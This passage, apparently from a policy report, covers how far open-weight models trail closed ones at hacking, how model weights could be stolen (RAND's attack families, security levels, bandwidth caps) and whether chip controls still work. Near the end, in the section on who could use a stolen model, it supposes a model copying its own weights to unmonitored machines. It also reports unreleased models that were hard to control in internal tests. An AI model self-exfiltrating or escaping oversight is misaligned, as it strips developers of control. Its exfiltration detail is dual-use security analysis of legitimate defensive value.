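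| One task that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One task that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved | V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

Open-weight models' low prices partly make up for their lag. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. Extra runs help when a model succeeds only some of the time, but not when it can't do a step at all.

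### Why other estimates differ

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and reached a similar result. It rated the model equal to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking ability, and equal to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in overall ability. CAISI places models on a single scale by pooling the results of many tests and jointly estimating task difficulty and model ability.

A lag of four months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3, and gave them points for each stage of building an attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the points, GPT-5.5 earned 41 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent. The two closed models had come out only in April, and the gap was large because closed models had improved so quickly that spring.

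CAISI's September assessment ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking, and in October Epoch AI quantified its lag behind closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index that combines about fifteen tests, most of which Epoch AI describes as measuring how well a model can build exploits. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The leading closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

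Epoch's result falls within AISI's range of four to seven months if the gap is measured between release dates, as AISI does. Epoch reported six to seven months because it counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. GPT-5.4 came out less than six months before those weights, and GPT-5.5 came out four months before them.

Estimates are harder to reconcile when the tests cover different abilities. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind across all the abilities it tested, while AISI put the same model five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. Lyptus, using 291 tasks, put open models 5.7 months behind at hacking and found that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the lag equals one doubling, so open models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as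 the best closed models can.

There is much less evidence about biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI warns against applying its result beyond hacking.

### Two Kimi models

AISI said in July that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two Moonshot AI models helped answer that question.

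The first was Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together in July before its weights came out. CAISI (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench it never ran code of its choosing on the target, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed models on Raschka's general index, so it was much closer to them in general ability than in building exploits.

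Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights in November. By then AISI had built harder simulated networks with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three of these networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and offers only to selected users. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. The one-attempt difference is not meaningful with so few attempts, but the test is good evidence that the models are close.

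Open models had therefore repeated the April jump by November. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Even with a steady gap, anyone could now download a model able to attack a modestly protected network. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost AISI about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to alter it or trick it into helping.

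### How open models keep up

Developers of open models do their own research, use methods that others have published and, in some cases, train on the outputs of closed models. How much each contributes is disputed, and the answer affects whether the United States could make the lag longer.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain without training a new base model. In its announcement, quoted by noze, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.2 only two months earlier. Part of the post-training was practice at finding security flaws, which doesn't require another developer's model because the training environment can show whether an attempt worked.

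Published research lets a developer adopt a method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. Open developers can also study each other's weights. Competitors learn even from a closed release that an ability is achievable and worth spending money on.

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions or tasks. A developer that relies on it tends to stay behind, since somebody else has to build the stronger model first. Distillation also works badly for anything the stronger model won't do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. That would make sense if the filters on American models had blocked the answers it could have learned from, though there are other possible explanations, such as less practice at such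 tasks.

Outsiders who have only the finished model struggle to prove that it was distilled from another. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. GPT-5.5 had been out for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 appeared, which is a short but not impossible time to collect answers and train on them.

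Three US security agencies made a much broader accusation on 8 September 2026, that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had carried out "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

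If the US official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag considerably by catching and banning accounts that harvest answers. GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt this, since practice alone can produce large gains. But a developer would also use another model's answers during post-training, so Z.ai's account of where the gains came from doesn't rule out distillation.

### Who uses open models

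Many American companies have decided that a model a few months behind the best closed ones is good enough. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Companies choose Chinese models partly because the best American open model trails the best Chinese one. By Raschka's measure, the gap was about three months in December.

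The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. These measures might make the country less dependent on Chinese developers, but they would do little about misuse, because attackers don't need federal contracts and can use American open models just as well.

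Adoption also varies widely between models. CAISI found that a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Download counts are a poor guide to danger because a criminal group needs only one download, and a company that serves a model to thousands of customers may also need only one.

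### Whether the lag gives defenders time

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, because people with access to the strongest closed models can use them before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Within about four to seven months, someone has to find and report a flaw, the software's maintainers have to confirm it, then write and release a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install the fix.

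AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the later stages still depend heavily on people. A published fix can also help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For a flaw like that, the time that matters is how long users' browsers take to update, and the months between the closed model's release and the open one's no longer help defenders.

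The argument also depends on who has the stronger model. The selected defenders who received Mythos Preview had a head start before GLM-5.3 was released. A small software project outside that group could first download a comparable model on the same day as attackers. Closed models that anyone can buy are only a partial substitute, because filters meant for attackers can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when investigating its own breach.

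Organisations without special access still benefit when a supplier uses the four extra months to fix software that updates automatically. They can also improve their basic security, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can update benefits much less from either, because it will still have that equipment when the four months end.

Each time a stronger closed model appears, defenders have a limited time to fix the flaws it can find before open-weight models can find them too. Often they have not yet dealt with the flaws that the previous closed model could find. After the wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, news reports described security response teams as strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take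 a long time to level off.

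## Theft of weights that are still secret

Closed models give defenders a head start only while the weights stay secret. A thief who copies the weights does not have to wait months for an open-weight equivalent. The harm depends on how much better the stolen model is than anything the thief could have downloaded, and on whether the thief has the chips to run it.

### Why weights are worth stealing

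A single file of weights holds the result of everything a developer spent on training. Someone who steals the training data or code still has to train the model, which is why RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on the weights.

The thief also escapes every safeguard the developer runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI can enforce that restriction on its own servers but not on a stolen copy. The copy would still have the refusals trained into its weights, but a thief can remove them as easily as someone who downloads an open model.

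Nobody can recall a stolen copy either. When RAND published its report, it knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently. Meta's first LLaMA model, meant for approved researchers, leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model leaked in early 2024.

Theft is worse than publication in one respect. When a company publishes a model, defenders can download it on the same day as attackers, but if a thief keeps quiet, only the thief and the developer have it. The developer may not know about the theft and so has no reason to warn anyone. If the thief takes the weights early, the developer may not yet have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, said that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. A developer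 might plan to run a risky model only under close monitoring, which a thief in a hurry would probably skip.

### Ways to reach the file

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine families. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation, which needs no access to the weights file. The other four are eavesdropping on isolated networks, getting physical access to the machines, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring employees.

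Most of these methods have worked against well-defended targets. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by starting with less secure companies in its supply chain. The group Lapsus$, many of whose members were apparently teenagers, tricked people to get into the chip company Nvidia and took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Insiders may not need to break in. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, cites an engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

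The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 methods out of reach for criminal groups and anyone weaker, but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore not have considered these eight. The scores assume an average technology company with basic defences, so they don't give the odds of a successful theft from OpenAI or Anthropic.

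The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. Some of that disagreement is hard to resolve with public evidence, because most state operations stay secret. RAND thinks its list of methods probably understates what states can do, since it can include only those that somebody has discovered or disclosed.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND then worked out the security level a company would need to stop each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

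| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
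| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use, and eight independent layers |

RAND adds the extra layers because it assumes that some defences will fail. From SL3 upwards, it expects the attacker to know about flaws that the defender doesn't, or to have a valid login already. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant for, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

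The levels are a rough guide, because a company can be strong in one area and weak in another. For example, excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed employee. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Where the leading companies stand

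The two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are still around SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached it.

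Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since many of RAND's measures cannot be seen from outside. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report, which described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer could keep such attackers out, and that it was investing heavily to do so.

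This fits Anthropic's earlier policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes. The policy aimed to protect weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covered state programmes only when they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

Outside estimates have changed little in almost three years. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart thought in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. These were informal judgements, and the companies have spent a lot on security since. Ladish saw Anthropic's security team grow from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

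The ratings may not have risen further partly because attackers have also improved. RAND defines its levels by who a system can keep out, so a company that changes nothing can slip down the scale as hacking gets easier. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to give poorly resourced attackers more power. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported an example in September, when researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude model. Stealing a company's weights takes much more than breaking in, but three people are also far fewer than the criminal group that SL3 should stop.

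### Why file size helps the defender

Stealing a model's weights takes time because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection, a thief would need 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to transfer it.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
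|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

Data centres normally have very fast connections, so a thief inside one could copy the weights out before anybody noticed. If the hardware caps the outgoing speed at 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes three months, which gives the defender much longer to notice it. The thief could halve the time by compressing each weight to 4 bits, though the model would lose some quality. Even so, a cap works against attackers nobody has detected, which few other defences do.

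The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limiting the speed of outgoing connections. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both could be right, depending on how the model is used. A token of text takes up roughly 4 bytes, so a public service that sends customers a million tokens a second needs an outgoing connection of at least 32 megabits a second. A thief able to use that capacity could send a terabyte in about three days. A small research team that needs only a thousand tokens a second could work under a cap that stretched the theft to almost eight years. A speed limit therefore protects a model that a company keeps for internal research much better than one it sells to millions of people.

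A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying weights out on a portable disk. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the higher security levels also control who and what enters the room. The cap is even less help in protecting research secrets because, as Thiergart points out, a valuable improvement in training methods may be only a few lines of code, which an engineer can remember.

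### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025, wants companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The first draft of its standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, concentrates on what companies have to start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

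In the draft, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved software can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. Anyone who needs to move more data must carry it on encrypted disks. Staff can't enter the most secure areas alone, and two people must authorise critical operations on the weights.

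Several protections that the standard needs don't exist yet or may not work. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips fall short. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, protecting the chip's memory still depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers don't design their chips to resist physical attack. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance connection is safe from a determined state. If none is, companies would struggle to train a model across several sites.

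The cost may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, and other people would suffer much of the harm if its model were stolen. Thiergart suggested rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that governments should require companies to do more. Companies do sometimes put security ahead of speed voluntarily. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

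### What a thief would want

This effort makes sense only if somebody would gain enough from stealing the weights. Banerjee considers the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that the author says was written hastily, and finds several of them weak.

Selling access to the stolen model is one of the weak motives for theft. Banerjee argues that Russia, for instance, lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A public service would also risk exposing the theft, because a developer can train its model to respond unusually to a secret phrase and then try that phrase on a suspicious competitor's service. Selling the weights privately to another government might bring in more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that many buyers would pay so much if an open-weight model were nearly as good.

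The weights are also of limited help in building the next model, because they reveal the architecture but not the experiments and training methods that produced it. However, Banerjee adds that an attacker capable of stealing the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too.

Misuse is a stronger motive. A thief could strip the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, hacking or weapons development. Another motive is early access to an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. An activist might also steal a model to publish it. Banerjee thinks this is very unlikely, and that governments have a good reason not to publish models they steal, because admitting the theft would harm them diplomatically.

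### If open models are only months behind

Banerjee's doubts about resale suggest a broader argument against treating theft as the central danger. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who failed to steal a closed model could download an equally good open one a few months later. Theft therefore gains the thief only those few months, and it should matter less as open models improve.

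Open-weight models soon catch up with the closed models that companies have released. At hacking, they were about four to seven months behind in 2026. Even a country with no AI companies of its own could therefore download a model comparable to one already on sale within a year. This makes some of the larger claims about theft hard to believe of such models, including the warning in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

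A stolen model can be valuable even if open models match it within a few months. Someone with a stolen copy of Claude Mythos Preview could have looked for the same software flaws as the defenders who had early access to it, and exploited them before anyone had fixed them. A spy agency that used such flaws to get into government networks might keep its access long after an open model caught up. But a gang sending fraudulent emails would gain almost nothing from a few months of better writing.

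Improvements in open models will not by themselves make theft matter less, because theft loses its value only if open models catch up with closed ones. If both improve at the same rate, a thief still gains a lead of the same number of months over open models. That lead may become more valuable, because the abilities that only the stolen model has will be more dangerous.

AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones at hacking may have shortened since 2025, although the evidence is thin. But the closed developers' lead may grow, because they can use their best models to speed up their own research, and if they release fewer of those models, competitors will have less to distil from. The evidence from released models doesn't show a widening gap so far, but it doesn't cover the models that companies keep to themselves.

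### Stronger models behind closed doors

A thief gains a longer advantage by stealing a model before its release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in December. Someone who steals the weights in January has an eleven-month lead over the open-weight model, compared with five months for someone who steals them on release day. If the company never releases the model, the thief's advantage lasts until another developer independently builds an equivalent.

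Companies do hold such models, though it is uncertain how much stronger they are. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that seemed more powerful than its Mythos models. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains.

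By November the claims were much stronger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress the danger, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

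Discoveries like these can be dangerous in themselves. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. Someone who stole those findings wouldn't need the model, but a thief who had the model might be able to reproduce them and could look for others that the company hadn't found.

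Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make the weights more valuable to a thief, because stealing them would be the only way to get the model. It could also make them easier to protect, because a model with no public customers can run on an isolated network with a strict limit on data transfer speed, which is the setup the SL5 draft mainly addresses. Without those precautions, though, keeping a model in-house would make its weights a more valuable target without improving their protection.

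### Speeding up a rival's research

Stealing an internal model would matter most if the model could do a large share of AI research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. A rival that stole it and got the full benefit could do 30 months of ordinary research in six months. A country that was behind might then overtake the country it stole from, and the value of the theft would no longer depend on how soon an open model matched the original.

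The size of that gain depends on what the rival already has. If its own models made research four times as fast, it would have done 24 months' worth of research in the same period without the theft, so the theft would add six months' worth rather than 24. The rival also needs chips to run many copies of the stolen model and to carry out the experiments they propose. A company with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would probably get a much smaller speed-up than OpenAI.

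Thiergart gives a different reason to keep investing in security even if China catches up. When two countries are close and progress is fast, each has more to gain from sabotaging the other's models or training data, and the victim might not recover in time. This is a good argument for secure data centres, but it concerns sabotage rather than theft, and would apply even if the weights were worth nothing to a thief.

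### Who could use a stolen frontier model

Someone with stolen weights still has to pay for inference. Running one copy of a trillion-weight model at a useful speed takes at least a server full of data-centre chips. Many organisations can afford that, but not a plan that needs thousands of copies. The four attackers therefore differ both in whether they could steal a frontier model and in what they could do with it.

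A lone novice has almost no chance of stealing a model's secret weights, and would benefit from a theft only if somebody else published them. The novice would then have to rent hardware to run the model or wait for someone to offer it as a service, as with any other very large open-weight model.

A criminal group could rent enough servers to run a few copies of a stolen model, which might be enough to find software flaws. But a company at SL3 should be able to keep such a group out, and the group could much more easily download a model like GLM-5.3 for free. Criminals have good reason to attack AI companies for money or customer data, but for most of them, a secret model's extra ability would not justify the effort of stealing it.

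States are the attackers who could both steal a frontier model and make full use of it, and AI companies' current defences aren't built to stop the best state operations. China has large data centres and skilled AI companies, so it could use a stolen model for research. But its companies already make the best open-weight models, and it would gain little from a model that had been on sale for months. It would gain most from an unreleased one. Russia has fewer chips and would struggle to use a stolen model to speed up research on a large scale, but it could still run enough copies for a hacking campaign.

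An insider may be able to take the weights more easily than any outsider but usually can't run them at scale, so the danger comes from whoever receives the copy. RAND's list of methods for stealing weights includes bribing employees, extorting them, and getting an agent hired, all of which let a state use an insider's access instead of breaking in.

The insider might also be the model itself. Banerjee includes the possibility that a model copies its own weights to machines its developer doesn't monitor. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specifically against it. Many of the same defences would apply, including the limit on how fast data can leave. A model that got out would still need to find chips to run on, as it would if a person had stolen it.

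## Compute as a point of control

Anyone who steals or downloads the weights of a large model still needs chips to run it. Many policy researchers want to control AI through its hardware because governments can count chips but can't track copies of a file. Published weights weaken this approach because the developer has already done the training, which takes the most hardware.

### The case for governing compute

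Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known case for controlling compute. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. Creating the most dangerous AI capabilities takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Governments can detect and measure compute on that scale.
3. Very few companies make the chips, so governments can control the supply.
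4. Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let other people use them.
5. Controlling compute therefore controls who gets the capability.

The last step goes further than Sastry and colleagues do. They say that compute can play an important part in governing AI, and that other policies will have to deal with dangerous uses that need little compute. But people who hope to prevent misuse by controlling chips need something close to the stronger claim to be true.

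Good evidence supported each step in 2024. Training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips in a building with its own cooling and a large power supply, and only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres. Rules aimed at these chips would also affect almost no one else, because the chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of those produced in 2022.

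Chips are also easier to withhold than algorithms or data, because two people can't use the same computing power at the same time and a chip's owner can cut off any user. The US government tried to restrict access to one algorithm, RSA encryption, in the 1970s and failed.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, and training to enrichment, the slow and expensive process that makes uranium usable in a bomb. They find the comparison encouraging because governments have had some success in monitoring enrichment. The comparison works well for a model that stays with its developer, but it fails once the developer publishes the weights, because people can copy weights but not enriched uranium.

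### Thresholds for training compute

A government that uses compute as a point of control has to decide how much compute should trigger oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. For models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone design a weapon, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order also covered any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

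The main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was very high. Reaching it would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost roughly $520 million at the chip speeds and 2024 rental prices that Sastry and colleagues assume, so no university lab or start-up would have reached it by accident. By Vonk's estimate, removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, less than 1/400,000 of the cost of reaching the threshold.

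Regulators like thresholds of this kind because a developer can work out the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, while better chips make each operation cheaper. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Specialised models may also need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 required.

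Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. That is a good reason to expect a compute threshold to catch the leading developers. It is a much weaker reason to expect the threshold to catch models at a fixed level of danger, because each year more developers can reach that level without crossing the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least annually.

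A regulator who counts only pre-training compute can also miss improvements made in post-training. Z.ai says that all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, so the two models would have looked the same by that measure.

### What publication does to the argument

A government that knew what every large data centre in the world was training would still know nothing about a criminal group that later downloaded the weights of one of those models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and rented one server for a week. The government would have known that Z.ai was working on GLM-5.3, but Z.ai announced that itself.

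Dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute to create, but once a model that has them is published, attackers no longer need to create them themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that hostile states and criminals can use open models without the resources needed to design one from scratch.

Running a language model is much harder to detect than training one on thousands of chips. The training run uses a conspicuous amount of power, but a single server running a model looks like any other busy server, and a laptop running one doesn't stand out at all. Refusing access also achieves less, because someone who needs only a few chips can try hundreds of other sellers or buy the hardware second-hand. The narrow supply chain doesn't help much because it restricts only new chips, and millions of older ones already exist.

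Some proposed controls on chips could restrict the training of large models without restricting the use of finished ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could link enough chips to train a large model. This might work well against training, but copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, so each could still run on its own approved group.

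Once a model's weights are published, governments can't control access to it, but they can still limit how much someone does with it by restricting compute. A person with eight chips can run a few copies of a large model. Running thousands of copies for a month requires buying or renting far more chips, and the supplier may notice. How much this control helps depends on how many attacks need scale. AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each, which suggests that some do not.

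Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that running one copy of a model takes so little compute that it would be extremely difficult to find the computers being used, and that people could share weights online or steal them. They therefore argued for controlling training, because controls on use would come too late. Their argument still holds for openly released models if governments can reach every developer who might publish a dangerous model before the developer trains it.

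That condition is hard to meet. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The US government has little direct power over them, so its main tool is restricting their access to chips. It has done this since October 2022, and Chinese developers have still published models only months behind the best closed ones. This doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, because nobody knows how good those models would have been without them. But developers have got around the restrictions by smuggling chips, linking larger numbers of weaker ones, and renting computing time in other countries. In the longer term, restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave the United States with less control than it started with.

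### The American rule that exempted open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, under the Biden administration. The framework was the first US export rule to cover both chips and model weights. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

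The government exempted published weights from licensing because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. NTIA had given similar advice in 2024, recommending that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some of them later. Licensing would also have been awkward, because an exporter applies for permission to send something to a particular buyer, and a company that posts weights online doesn't know who will download them.

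The exemption also reflected doubts about whether a ban could work. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that government safety reviews should cover open-weight models and that models that fail should be illegal. It quoted an objection from the reporter Tony Peng, who expects that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while people abroad would still download the model. Peng is probably right about models that are already public. His objection has less force against a rule that applies before an American company publishes a model, because nobody could download it yet, but such a rule wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

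A second exemption sensibly covered closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there is little reason to smuggle a model's weights when a better model is free. But each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. Open developers, including Chinese ones, would in effect have decided how much of the American rule still applied.

### What became of the rule

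On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in late February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

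In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the old rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

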